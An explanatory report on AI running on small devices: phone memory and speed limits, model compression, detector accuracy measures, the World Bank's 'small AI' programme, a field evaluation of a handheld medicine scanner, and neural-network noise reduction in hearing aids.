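# AI on small devices and in assistive technology as an alternative to frontier-lab competition

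## How AI fits on small devices, and what "small" and "narrow" mean

On-device AI runs on hardware its user owns, such as a hearing aid, a watch, a home sensor or a phone, without sending the input to a company's servers. Most public attention goes instead to the frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that compete to train the most capable general-purpose models. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Can useful AI on modest hardware be an alternative to this competition to build ever larger models, and is it any safer?

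How AI fits on a small device depends on where the model runs and how open-ended its task is. The word "small" is often used without separating the two. A model can run on a chip inside the device, on a phone, or on a server reached over the internet. A narrow system does one stated task and has a limited set of possible outputs, while a general-purpose model accepts open-ended requests across many tasks.

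AI models can be small or large, and narrow or general, in any combination. The engineering blog post *From TinyML to Tiny Language Models* (derekmolloy.ie, 2026) describes a circuit board, priced at about €35, that recognises spoken keywords without an internet connection. Networks for that job are small and narrow, and fit in a few tens of kilobytes. Apple's 3-billion-parameter language model is general but small enough to run on an iPhone. A weather model in a data centre is large and narrow, while Claude and Gemini are large and general. A small device can also call a large model. Under the framework described in Apple's *What's new in iOS 27*, an app can use either the model on the phone or a cloud model such as Claude or Gemini, in which case the model does not run on the phone.

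European law already draws a rough distinction between size and generality. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large body of data takes about that many operations, so a model that fits on a phone can qualify. A model trained with ten times as much computation does not qualify if it can only transcribe speech, play chess or forecast weather. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy for generality.

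### Training and inference

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. In a keyword spotter, the input is a snippet of sound converted to numbers, and the last layer produces a score for each word on the spotter's list. The weights, with a few similar numbers, are the model's parameters.

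Training sets a network's weights. An algorithm runs the network on one example after another, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Inference means running the trained network on new input, with the weights fixed. A phone or watch usually does only inference, using a network trained elsewhere.

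A language model scores every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A 200-token answer therefore takes about 200 passes, and in an ordinary model every pass uses all the weights. This repetition is much of the reason language models are hard to run on phones.

### The memory sum

The space that the weights need is simple to work out:

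memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 16 bits each, a common format for trained models, 3 billion parameters take 6 GB. At 4 bits each they take 1.5 GB.

An app can use only part of an 8 GB phone's memory, because the operating system and other apps occupy much of it. *Mobile AI is different* (Separate Concerns, 2026), written by a developer of mobile AI, puts the amount an app can reliably use at about 2 GB; beyond that, the system may shut the app down. Shekar, Krishnan and Jain (2026), in *Nexus*, tested an 8 GB phone and put the practical limit below 2.5 GB. With other apps open, the phone had 2.7 to 2.9 GB free. Their software blocked a 2.6-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which needed about 2.5 GB in all, because loading it would have left too little memory for the system.

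So the 6 GB version doesn't fit and the 1.5 GB version does, but with less room to spare than the formula implies. The formula gives only 1.3 GB for the weights of that 2.6-billion-parameter model. Much of the rest goes to a cache of intermediate results, which grows with the conversation. Files labelled "4-bit" also tend to be larger than calculated, because some formats keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision. One 1.7-billion-parameter model took 1.06 GB instead of the expected 0.85 GB.

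The limit on the size of model a phone can run is moving in both directions. By 2026 flagship phones could run models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters at 4 bits, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). In July, MacRumors' *Apple Exploring Ways to Run Much Larger AI Models Directly on iPhones* (2026) relayed a report that the startup PrismML had fit a 27-billion-parameter model onto an iPhone 17 Pro. At 4 bits the model's weights alone would take up 13.5 GB, so PrismML presumably compressed it much further. Meanwhile, memory has become expensive, and Separate Concerns notes that Google's Pixel 11 Pro has less of it than the Pixel 10 Pro.

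### Delay, heat and power

A model that fits on a device may still run slowly. For each new token, the processor has to fetch the weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues tested an add-on AI chip rated at 40 trillion operations per second. Running a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it produced 6.9 tokens per second. That is slow for a chip with so much computing power, though still faster than people read, which is about 4.8 tokens per second according to a study cited in *EnerInfer* (2026). Long inputs also delay the start of the answer. On the phone that Shekar and colleagues used, the first word appeared about 18 seconds after a 1,200-token prompt.

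Phones also have no fan, so when the chip gets hot, the system lowers the chip's clock speed to protect the hardware and the user's hand. Tummalapalli and colleagues had an iPhone 16 Pro write the same essay 20 times in a row, and it lost roughly 40 percent of its peak speed within three runs. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra lost about 15 percent over the 20 runs. Both phones were still usable, but a one-answer demonstration overstates the speed a phone can sustain.

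Whether local computing saves energy depends on the device. In one text-polishing test, *EnerInfer* reports that a phone drew over 38 percent more power when it ran the model itself than when it sent the job to the cloud. On a tiny sensor, local computing can save energy, because the radio may use more energy to transmit a measurement than the processor would use to analyse it.

Differences between phones are larger than any of these effects. In *Mobile AI Factory*, Li, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) ran the same 0.6-billion-parameter model with the same software on four Android phones. A OnePlus 15, a current flagship, generated 72 tokens per second, while a Redmi 9A, a budget phone, generated 1.7. Such slow output is an obstacle to bringing on-device AI to people without expensive hardware.

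### Making models fit

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can express only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks, gives each block its own scale, and rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 steps on that scale. The rounding reduces accuracy. When Shekar and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 300 school science questions, it scored 71.0 percent at 16 bits and between 62.7 and 65.3 percent in three 4-bit formats. Even so, a large model stored at low precision usually outperforms a small one stored at high precision. At 3 bits, the same model took 860 MB and predicted text clearly better than a 360-million-parameter model from the same family that took 724 MB at 16 bits, but it lost this advantage at 2 bits.

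The rounding method also affects how well a compressed model performs. Li and colleagues compressed one small model with two different 4-bit methods and had it sort requests into 151 categories. It scored 0.767 out of 1 with one method and 0.659 with the other. A "4-bit" label is therefore weak evidence of quality, and testing the original model cannot replace testing the compressed file.

Pruning removes weights, or whole groups of them, that contribute little to the output. It works well for image recognition, but Reddi notes in *Generative AI at the Edge* that it tends to make language models less coherent unless engineers do it carefully. Distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, which must already exist. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97 percent of the larger model's language-understanding performance and ran 60 percent faster.

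Manufacturers have also changed the chips. A neural processing unit, or NPU, devotes most of its silicon to a large array of circuits that multiply and add, whereas an ordinary processor uses most of its silicon to support any kind of program. The NPU's memory sits near these circuits because fetching a number from distant memory takes far more energy than multiplying it. An NPU speeds up only the operations its designers built in, and the main processor does the rest.

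The last remedy is to give the model a narrower task. Li and colleagues gave small models extra training on one task at a time and compared them on ten tasks with two much larger models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek v4 Flash. The small models beat both on five tasks and matched them on three. In picking out biomedical terms from text, a 517 MB model scored 0.828 and Claude scored 0.652. The comparison somewhat favored the small models, since the large ones were given only five examples of each task, and the gaps were widest where the answer had to follow a strict format. Still, the results show that a phone-sized model can be the better choice for a fixed task.

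In *Less Is More*, Oliveira (2026) reached a similar result after a more ambitious design failed. He was building a word-guessing game for Android and wanted a small general-purpose model to invent whole puzzles: the word, its category, its difficulty and five hints. The models he tried produced words with the wrong number of letters, broke the required format and switched to English. After five days of repairs, he took the words from a prepared list and had the model write only three short hints, with fixed text as a fallback. The model in the finished game is still general-purpose, but its task is now nearly narrow.

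### Measuring errors

Many narrow systems are detectors, which either flag a person or event or do not. Four counts describe how a detector did: true positives (real cases it flagged), false negatives (real cases it missed), true negatives (non-cases it left alone) and false positives (false alarms). The standard measures follow from them:

- Sensitivity, the share of real cases that the detector flags = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)
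- Specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives)
- Base rate, how common the condition is among the people monitored = real cases ÷ everyone monitored
- Positive predictive value, the probability that a flagged person has the condition = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Suppose a device monitors 1,000 people, 20 of whom have a condition (a base rate of 2 percent). With a sensitivity of 90 percent, it flags 18 of the 20. With a specificity of 95 percent, it also flags 49 of the 980 healthy people. Only 18 of its 67 alerts are right, so its positive predictive value is 27 percent. If 200 of the 1,000 people had the condition, the same device would produce 180 correct alerts and 40 false ones, and its positive predictive value would be 82 percent. A wearer therefore can't judge how seriously to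 take an alert if the maker quotes only sensitivity and specificity.

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. In a well-calibrated system, for every confidence level c,

share of correct answers among those given with confidence c = c

If a device attaches "80 percent" to 100 alerts, about 80 should prove correct. If only 60 do, the device is overconfident.

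All of these measures require a fixed set of outputs and known correct answers to compare them with. A fall detector has both, since it only reports whether a person fell, and testers can establish whether the person did. A language model's free-form answer can be wrong in ways that no tester listed beforehand. This is the main reason to expect narrow systems to be easier to check, and it applies regardless of chip size.

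### What changes when a model leaves the server

The most obvious benefit of running AI on the device is privacy. An occupancy sensor can analyse its camera image locally and transmit only whether the room is occupied, though this protection is lost if the app uploads the results some other way. The device also keeps working when the network fails, which is nearly essential for a fall detector or a robot. It avoids sending data to a server and back, which can take tens to hundreds of milliseconds each way. There is no fee per request, but the user has to pay for the hardware, and running the model uses battery power.

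Small language models are less capable than large ones. They hold less knowledge and, as Reddi observes, generally hallucinate more, meaning they present more false statements as fact. Faults are also harder to find and fix when a model runs on the device. The provider of a cloud model can monitor its outputs and replace a faulty model for everyone at once, but the provider of an on-device model does not see its outputs and has to send a correction to every device as a download. Some devices will install it late, and any that stay offline will not get it.

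Compression may also weaken safeguards. Reddi warns that a pruned model could score almost as well as before on ordinary tests and yet stop refusing dangerous requests. He draws a curve on which the risk of errors and harmful output rises as models shrink, but he labels it hypothetical, so it should be treated as conjecture. The concern also applies only to models that generate text, since a keyword spotter does not refuse requests. But the difficulty of correcting faults after sale affects keyword spotters and chatbots equally.

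Many products now handle routine requests on the device and send hard ones to a larger model in the cloud. This recovers much of the capability lost by using a small model, and it lets the provider monitor the requests sent to the cloud. But only the requests that stay on the device are private and work offline, and users may especially want to keep some hard requests private, such as a question about a worrying symptom.

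## The World Bank's "small AI" programme and a handheld medicine scanner

The World Bank, which lends to poorer countries and advises their governments, promotes "small AI", its term for affordable, task-specific tools that run on everyday devices. It argues that these countries should build such tools rather than try to compete with the largest AI companies. RxScanner, a handheld device that checks whether a medicine is genuine, is a good test of the idea because bad medicines do great harm in poor countries, the scanner's task is narrow, and a laboratory can confirm whether its results are correct.

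### The argument for small AI

The Bank's case for small AI begins with the uneven distribution of computing power. In 2025 high-income countries had 97 percent of the capacity of the world's 500 leading supercomputers, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*. Low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent of the capacity in shared commercial data centres. High-income countries also attracted 91 percent of venture capital for AI. A poor country that wanted to train a frontier model would have to buy or rent nearly everything it needed from abroad.

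In its World Development Report of August 2026, the World Bank cautioned that building large AI models is not a realistic near-term goal for most developing countries, as The National (2026) reported. In the Bank's press release, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), chief economist Indermit Gill said that these countries can still benefit from AI by adapting small, cheap tools to local conditions, without large models or big data centres.

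The other half of the argument is that poor countries are short of experts. Paschal Donohoe, the Bank's chief knowledge officer, gave the example of Indian farmers who need soil analysis in their own language. Donohoe said in October 2026 that India will not have enough scientists to visit every small farm, but that an app could supply the information. Graphic Online's *World Bank says 'small AI' could transform developing countries* (2026) reports these remarks, along with Donohoe's much bolder claim that development which might have taken centuries could now happen within decades.

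The Bank recommends that local developers build on open-weight models, which they can adapt to a language or a task at modest cost, though it concedes that this takes considerable technical skill. Some small AI therefore depends on models that large companies trained. Mahesh Uttamchandani, a regional director at the Bank, said that small AI "doesn't necessarily compete" with the large innovations of bigger countries, as Gordon (2025) reported in *A World Bank expert thinks countries should leverage 'small AI'*.

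The Bank uses "small" loosely. Its blog post *Small AI, big impact* lists several examples. Nuru, a Kenyan app, diagnoses a diseased crop leaf from a photo and does not need continuous internet access. Rori, a maths tutor that students in Ghana use through WhatsApp, needs a connection for every exchange because its answers come from a server. A Ghanaian weather service sends its forecasts by text message, and the farmer's phone does no AI computing. These tools each have a narrow task and a low price for the user, but the computer running them may be large.

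### The gap in use

In April 2025, 0.7 percent of internet users in low-income countries were using ChatGPT, compared with 4.7 percent in lower-middle-income countries, 5.8 percent in upper-middle-income countries and 24 percent in high-income countries. The World Bank working paper *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) estimated these shares from web traffic data.

The estimates cover people who used ChatGPT that month, and the share who had ever tried it was presumably higher. They also leave out people who reach a model through another company's product. But only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, so ChatGPT's users made up about 0.2 percent of the population there.

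The World Bank also quotes a similar-sounding statistic in its April 2026 brief *Small AI, Big Impact*, which puts low-income countries' share of all ChatGPT usage at less than one percent. That share depends partly on how many people live in those countries, so it is a poorer measure of access.

More recent data suggest that the gap is still growing. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) found that the difference in generative AI adoption between the Global North and the Global South widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points between the first and second halves of 2025. General-purpose chatbots have not reached most people in the poorest countries. But the gap alone is weak evidence that smaller models would close it, because someone without a phone or a connection can't use most small AI either.

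### How RxScanner works

About one in ten medicines in low- and middle-income countries is substandard or falsified, and these medicines cause an estimated one million deaths a year. A falsified medicine is a deliberate fake, while a substandard one comes from a legitimate maker but fails its quality standard, often because it contains too little of the drug. Laboratories can detect both, but the tests are slow and expensive and destroy the sample.

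RxScanner, made by the company RxAll, is meant to give an answer on the spot. The Guardian Nigeria's *Deploying novel technology to detect fake drugs* describes it as a combination of spectroscopy, the measurement of how a material interacts with light, and AI models of each drug's "spectral signature". RxAll keeps its algorithm secret, but scanners of this type generally work as follows:

1. The scanner shines infrared light on the tablet. Each chemical in the tablet absorbs some wavelengths more than others.
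2. A sensor measures how much light comes back at each wavelength. The result is a curve called a spectrum, which reflects the drug and also the fillers and coating.
3. Software compares the curve with a reference profile, taken earlier from a genuine tablet of the same product. Two genuine tablets never give identical curves, so the software has to decide how much difference to tolerate.
4. An app on the user's phone shows whether the tablet matches.

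The comparison in step 3 can run on a server or on the phone. In 2019 it ran on a server in the United States. Adebayo Alonge, RxAll's founder, recounts in *Why Small AI Models Could Power Health Care Where Big Tech Cannot* that this made a single scan take more than five minutes when he was in a Cape Town hotel room, preparing to show the scanner to a government official. His engineers stripped the model down to what he calls "the essential medication parameters" and sent him the file within two hours. He loaded it onto his Android phone and gave the demonstration without an internet connection. RxAll later turned this version into a product, RxScanner Lite.

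The five-minute delay seems likely to have come from a slow connection or an overloaded server, though Alonge does not say. Distance alone can't explain it, since data normally travels to another continent and back in less than a second. Moving the model to the phone removed both problems, but it required a reduced model, and two hours left little time to test it. Alonge gives no accuracy figures for either version.

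### How accurate handheld scanners are

No published independent test appears to name RxScanner. The closest is *A comparative study between Near-Infrared (NIR) spectrometer and High-Performance Liquid Chromatography (HPLC)* (Maffioli and Anyakora, 2025), which tested an unnamed AI-powered handheld scanner in Nigeria. In November 2022, mystery shoppers bought branded medicines from more than 1,200 pharmacies in and around six cities. Maffioli and Anyakora checked the samples with the scanner and sent 246 of them to a laboratory, which measured how much of the drug each contained and failed any with less than 90 or more than 110 percent of the proper amount.

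| | Failed in the laboratory | Passed in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Failed by the scanner | 7 | 48 |
| Passed by the scanner | 55 | 136 |

The scanner caught only 7 of the 62 bad samples, a sensitivity of 11 percent. It also failed 48 of the 184 good ones, a specificity of 74 percent. Only 13 percent of the samples it failed were bad, compared with 29 percent of those it passed. A pharmacist who threw out everything the scanner failed would have been left with a slightly higher share of bad medicines than before.

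All 55 samples that the scanner failed were painkillers. It passed every antibiotic, antimalarial and blood-pressure drug, including 43 that the laboratory failed.

The scanner failed 55 of the 1,142 samples it tested, and all 55 were among the 246 that went to the laboratory. A random selection would have included far fewer of them. If the selection favoured samples that the scanner had failed, its true specificity was higher than 74 percent, but its true sensitivity was lower than 11 percent.

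The device was probably RxScanner. Before the study, The Guardian Nigeria reported that Maffioli and Anyakora planned to test RxScanner in the same six cities, using mystery shoppers and 20 drugs from the same five categories. Maffioli and Anyakora withheld the maker's name to protect its commercial interests, so the identification is an inference, and pharmacists can't use the result to choose a scanner. A device with a narrow task is easy to test, but someone still has to run the test and publish the result with the product's name. RxAll says it has supplied RxScanner to inspectors across Nigeria and to a wholesaler with more than 4,000 customers.

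#### Missing drugs and weak tablets

A scanner can't give a meaningful result for a drug that is missing from its reference library. When the Nigerian study began, the maker said its library held 3 of the 20 drugs, two of them brands of paracetamol. It then obtained samples of the others and added them, but the researchers did not control this work and never saw the results. They suspected the algorithm was better trained on painkillers than on the other drugs. Having the right drug in the library may not be enough, because brands use different fillers and a genuine tablet of one brand may not match the profile of another. The library therefore needs authentic samples of every product on sale, which are difficult and expensive to obtain.

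Tablets with too little of the drug are harder to detect than tablets with none. *Laboratory evaluation of twelve portable devices for medicine quality screening* (2021) tested scanners on good medicines and on several kinds of bad ones. One near-infrared device, the Neospectra 2.5, correctly identified every good sample and every fake that contained no drug or the wrong drug. But it passed all the samples with 80 percent of the correct dose and 16 of the 21 with half the dose. A mid-infrared device caught 12 of the 21 half-dose samples, but its user had to crush each tablet first.

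This is probably because a weak tablet contains the right drug and the usual fillers, so its spectrum has nearly the right shape. That may explain many of the misses in Nigeria, where the laboratory failed samples for fairly small errors in dose, but it doesn't explain the 48 false alarms.

#### The cost of each error

If a scanner passes a bad medicine, a patient may take a drug that does not work. A weak dose of an antibiotic can also help bacteria become resistant. If the scanner fails a good medicine, the pharmacy wastes stock or pays for a laboratory test, and the patient may go without treatment.

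Maffioli and Anyakora argue that makers should prioritize sensitivity, even at the expense of specificity. One way is to require a closer match before a tablet passes. But the right threshold depends on what the user can do after a failed scan. A strict one makes sense for an inspector who can send every failed sample to a laboratory, but less sense for a village pharmacist with one box of antimalarials and no laboratory within reach, because a false alarm could leave a sick child untreated.

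Price may have been a better guide than the scanner. Montás, Anyakora and Maffioli (2025) analysed the same 246 samples in *Is price associated with the quality of medicines?* and reported that a model using only price separated good medicines from bad with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sellers of fakes could defeat this check by charging more, so it can't replace a working scanner.

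### What small AI still needs

The Bank does not claim that small tools remove the need for infrastructure. Gill warned in June 2026 that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries where basic conditions are missing (Axios, *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity*, 2026). Almost a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa, for example, have no electricity, and more than two-thirds lack a consistent internet connection.

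On-device AI helps most with the cost of data. In low-income countries, a 5-gigabyte fixed broadband plan costs 29 percent of monthly income, compared with less than 3 percent in high-income countries. The World Bank's online data atlas, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, points out that an app that analyses leaf photos on the phone itself uses very little data. But farmers still need a suitable phone. In Li and colleagues' test, a small language model ran about 40 times more slowly on the budget phone than on the flagship, so a phone that can recognise a crop disease may be far too slow for a tutoring app that writes its own explanations.

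Both the Bank and Alonge acknowledge that offline devices also need occasional updates. An update to a medicine scanner may add the profile of a newly approved brand. A pharmacist who rarely connects the scanner to the internet will have an increasingly outdated library, perhaps without knowing it.

Local data is also scarce. About 19 percent of the world's people speak English, but 56 percent of the open datasets on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and data, are in English. The National quotes Gaurav Nayyar of the World Bank as saying that models trained from scratch on local languages and dialects now outperform some other models on those languages. The scanner needs a different kind of local data, the spectra of medicines sold in Nigerian pharmacies. A larger general-purpose model would not have had these spectra either.

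The weakest part of the Bank's case is the evidence on outcomes. In its April brief, the Bank says small AI "is already delivering results" and cites phone apps that diagnose crop pests and handheld devices that screen for tuberculosis, but it does not report how much farmers' harvests improved or how many tuberculosis cases the devices missed. Its best figure is for Rori, which costs about $5 per student a year and, according to Bank officials, produces learning gains equal to an extra year of schooling. Their blog post does not give the number of students who took part or describe what the comparison group received. The Bank's online repository, advertised in *Making AI Work for All* (2026), lists more than 100 uses of AI in over 65 countries, which is evidence of interest but gives little indication of whether people are better off.

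Researchers designed a trial of RxScanner that could answer this question. They planned to give the scanner to 39 randomly chosen pharmacies and compare the share of low-quality medicines on sale there with the share at 39 others. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Mobile-Based Platform for Medicines Quality Control* gives April 2025 as the date for results but lists no results.

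## Hearing aids that separate speech from noise with a neural network

Some recent hearing aids contain a neural network that separates speech from background noise as the wearer listens. They include the Sphere aids that the Swiss company Sonova sells under its Phonak brand, and the American company Starkey's aids with an Edge Mode feature. The task is about as narrow as the medicine scanner's, but researchers have tested these aids much more thoroughly. However, hearing-aid companies funded or took part in nearly all the trials.

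### Why noise is a problem

A basic hearing aid makes everything louder, including the noise. It does little to restore a damaged ear's ability to pick one sound out of several. *The Effect of Deep Neural Network Implementation on Speech Recognition, Listening Effort* (Folkeard, Ashkanichenarlogh and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 82 percent of wearers were satisfied with their aids overall, but only 70 percent with how well they heard conversation in background noise.

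Engineers describe the difficulty of a listening situation with the signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels (dB):

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀(speech power ÷ noise power)

At 0 dB, speech and noise have equal power. At 10 dB, the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at −3 dB, the noise has about twice the power of the speech.

Directional microphones are the standard remedy for background noise. The aid has two microphones a few millimetres apart, and sound from behind reaches the rear one slightly earlier. By delaying one signal and subtracting it from the other, the aid can cancel much of the sound from behind and keep the sound from in front. This works well when the wearer faces the speaker and the noise comes from elsewhere. But it can also suppress speech the wearer wants to hear. Seitz-Paquette, Keller and colleagues at Sonova give the example of a waiter speaking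 from behind the wearer's chair. Directional microphones also can't separate a voice from noise that comes from the same direction.

Hearing aids have long had noise-reduction software. According to *Hearing Smarter*, a review published in October 2026, traditional software made listening more comfortable but did not help people recognise more words.

### From microphone to ear

*Revolutionary Speech Understanding with Spheric Speech Clarity* (Hasemann and Krylova, 2024), a paper published by Phonak, outlines how Sphere's network processes sound. The hearing aid cuts the mixture of speech and noise from its microphones into very short frames. A Fourier transform, which splits a sound into its frequencies, divides each frame into 64 frequency bands. The network receives two numbers for each band, which together give its strength and its phase, meaning the timing of the wave. It then outputs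 a mask, a set of 64 gains that determine how far to turn down each band.

The aid applies the gains, reassembles the bands into a sound wave, amplifies the result to suit the wearer's hearing loss and plays it into the ear. It repeats this every few milliseconds.

Phonak trained the network on 22 million sound samples. Each training example paired a noisy clip with the clean speech the network should produce from it. To compare candidate networks, the company used nearly a million ratings from about 350 listeners to build another network that predicts how people would rate a clip for noise, sound quality and overall appeal. Phonak needed all three scores because a network can remove more noise and still make a clip sound worse.

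The wearer starts Edge Mode manually. The aid then analyses the surroundings and applies stronger settings than its default program would, using a neural network to guide the noise reduction.

Both systems run entirely on the aid. A cloud server would be too slow, because some sound passes around the earpiece and reaches the eardrum directly, and the wearer would hear the aid's delayed copy as an echo.

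#### A mask on three bands

Suppose one frame has only three bands, with power measured in arbitrary units, and the network correctly estimates the share of each band's power that is speech. The aid then multiplies each band's power by that share.

| Band | Speech before | Noise before | Gain | Speech after | Noise after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 80 | 0.2 | 4 | 16 |
| Middle | 72 | 8 | 0.9 | 64.8 | 7.2 |
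| High | 8 | 12 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | | 72 | 28 |

The overall signal-to-noise ratio rises from 0 dB to about 4 dB, but the ratio within each band doesn't change, because the gain turns down speech and noise together. All of the improvement comes from turning down the noisier bands, which also removes 28 percent of the speech power, including four-fifths of the speech in the low band.

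Narrow bands and short frames reduce this problem, since speech and noise are less likely to fill the same narrow band at the same instant. Phonak's mask can also adjust the phase, which the example leaves out. The network's mistakes do more damage. If it wrongly gave the middle band a gain of 0.2, the speech there would fall from 72 to about 14, and most of the voice would be lost for that instant.

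### The DEEPSONIC chip

Sphere's network has 4.5 million parameters, less than a six-hundredth as many as Apple's language model for phones. It is still demanding for a hearing aid because it has to run continuously while there is noise, which Phonak says takes 7.7 billion operations per second. No existing hearing-aid chip could do that, so Phonak designed its own, called DEEPSONIC. The chip has 420 million transistors and runs at 50 MHz, and Phonak says it had 53 times the computing power of any other chip in the industry when it launched in 2024. A second chip handles the ordinary processing. It also switches the network on automatically when it detects a noisy place, a Phonak audiologist told AudiologyOnline.

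In tests by Tummalapalli and colleagues, the add-on AI chip that struggled with a small language model had a rating about 5,000 times as high. A chip with a far lower rating can still be useful if its task is narrow.

Hasemann and Krylova do not give the delay or the battery life. The "few milliseconds" figure comes from a Sonova engineer's talk, which HearingTracker's *Phonak EON Takes Sphere's AI Performance Into a Smaller, More Accessible Era* describes. It is the interval between outputs, and the total delay from microphone to ear may be longer.

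HearingTracker calls the original Sphere power-hungry, a problem that Phonak largely fixed with a later software update. In August 2026 Phonak launched a successor, EON, with a more efficient chip called HYPERSONIC. The company quotes up to 38 hours per charge, or about 22 hours with a mixture of streaming and noise removal. Its press release says EON uses 37 percent less power than the previous generation (Phonak, 2026). HearingTracker's more detailed account applies that figure only to noise-removal processing, where savings of 25 percent from the chip and 16 percent from the retrained network compound to 37 percent. The saving for the whole aid is presumably smaller.

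### What the trials found

Most trials compare a program that has the network with one that lacks it, but the two programs often differ in other ways. Folkeard and colleagues came closest to isolating the network. Twenty experienced wearers, aged 63 to 86, repeated sentences at 0 dB with Sphere aids in four settings:

- no noise processing
- the network alone
- directional microphones with conventional noise reduction
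- directional microphones with the network

The wearers did not know which setting was on. The background was either babble from six talkers or speech-shaped noise, a steady sound with the same balance of frequencies as speech.

With the speaker in front and babble all around, the network alone was no better than no processing. The two directional settings improved scores by about 25 percent on average and did not differ significantly from each other. The network was more useful in steady noise, where combining it with directional microphones scored about 11 points higher on an adjusted percentage scale than either the network alone or the microphones with conventional noise reduction.

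It also helped when babble surrounded the wearer and the speaker was at the side. There the combination scored about 12 points higher than directional microphones with conventional noise reduction. The two settings used different directional systems, however, so the microphones may explain part of the gap. Averaged over all conditions, the combination had the best scores and the lowest ratings of listening effort. Folkeard and colleagues work mainly at Western University in Canada, but several work for Sonova.

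They suspect that the network did poorly in babble because it kept intelligible fragments of the competing voices. This is a basic limit of training a network to keep speech, because much of the noise in a restaurant is speech.

#### Edge Mode

A trial at Stanford University, *Effectiveness of deep neural networks in hearing aids for improving signal-to-noise ratio* (2025), had nearly the opposite result. Twenty people with an average age of 77 wore Starkey aids for four weeks, then took four listening tests with Edge Mode on and with the aid's default program. In babble, they recognised about 10 percent more single words with Edge Mode on, and on two other tests they could cope with about 1 dB more noise. The effect sizes were 1.16 for the single words and 0.78 and 0.42 for the other two tests (0.2 is usually called small and 0.8 large). In speech-shaped noise, the one type tested in which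 Sphere's network did well, Edge Mode made no difference.

The researchers think Starkey probably trained the network mostly on babble. If so, a network's benefit depends heavily on its training data, which buyers can't see.

Edge Mode changes more than one setting, so the trial doesn't show exactly how much the network contributed. But in one of the tests with a 1 dB gain, the speech and the babble came from the same loudspeaker, so directional microphones could hardly have separated them. Some other part of the processing probably helped.

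Measurements on a mannequin looked much more impressive, with Edge Mode improving the signal-to-noise ratio by up to 13 dB over an aid with no noise processing. But the default program already improved it by more than 7 dB in difficult scenes, so a wearer who switches to Edge Mode gains only the difference.

During the four weeks at home, the participants also rated Edge Mode through a phone app. About 30 percent of the activations were shams, in which the aid played its usual signal but did not change the sound. After allowing for these, they reported better understanding and less effort. Starkey funded the trial through a grant to Stanford, supplied the equipment and employed three of the authors.

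#### Listening effort

Someone who understands every word at a noisy dinner may still find the effort of listening exhausting. Vaisberg, Dang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this effort in *Brain benefits of deep learning-based noise management in experienced hearing aid users*. Twenty-six Sphere wearers listened to sentences in background babble and repeated the last word, while a headband shone near-infrared light through the forehead to track blood oxygen in the front of the brain.

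With the noise program on, listeners repeated about 14 percent more words correctly (an effect size of 0.52). Their average effort rating fell from 4.0 to 3.1 on a seven-point scale, a very large effect of 1.97. Oxygen levels also fell in the left prefrontal cortex, which earlier research had linked to effortful listening, but not in the middle or right prefrontal cortex.

The comparison program had neither the network nor directional microphones. The speech came from in front and the babble from behind, which is the best arrangement for directional microphones. Vaisberg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much the network and the microphones each contributed, but in HHTM's *New Research Uses Brain Imaging to Assess Listening Effort* (2025), a Sonova vice president credits the whole result to "AI-based noise reduction". Sonova recruited the participants from its own research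 database and employed some of the researchers.

#### "Twice as likely"

Phonak said in a 2026 press release that the latest version of the network makes users "twice as likely to understand every word from any direction", but the footnote cites a 2024 study of the first version. Seitz-Paquette and colleagues describe that trial, which Phonak ran itself. Twenty-seven wearers heard short commands at −3 dB from loudspeakers beside and behind them, and had to pick out a colour and a number.

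The figure of two is an odds ratio. For a listener who gets half the commands right, doubling the odds from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1 raises the score to 67 percent, which is a useful improvement but not twice as many correct commands. The noise was speech-shaped, the type in which Folkeard and colleagues later found the network more effective. The microphones were set to imitate a natural ear rather than to the noise program's directional default.

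In the second half of the trial, 26 of the wearers took the aids home, and a researcher later read to them in a noisy café. They didn't know which program was on, and 77 percent preferred the neural network to a program with directional microphones and conventional noise reduction. This is some of the best evidence that wearers like the effect in ordinary surroundings, though it comes from the manufacturer.

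#### People with more severe hearing loss

A Mayo Clinic group that included Sonova researchers studied people whose hearing is poor enough to consider a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the hearing nerve electrically. In 2024 the group found that Sphere's noise program improved these people's understanding of sentences by 27.5 percent, as Vaisberg and colleagues report. In 2025 Kolberg, Holbert and colleagues reported in *DNN-Based Noise Reduction Significantly Improves Bimodal Benefit in Background Noise* that the network also helped people who have an implant in one ear and wear a hearing aid in the other. These gains may not apply to the typical wearer, who has milder hearing loss. Results from a trial at Purdue University do not appear to be public yet.

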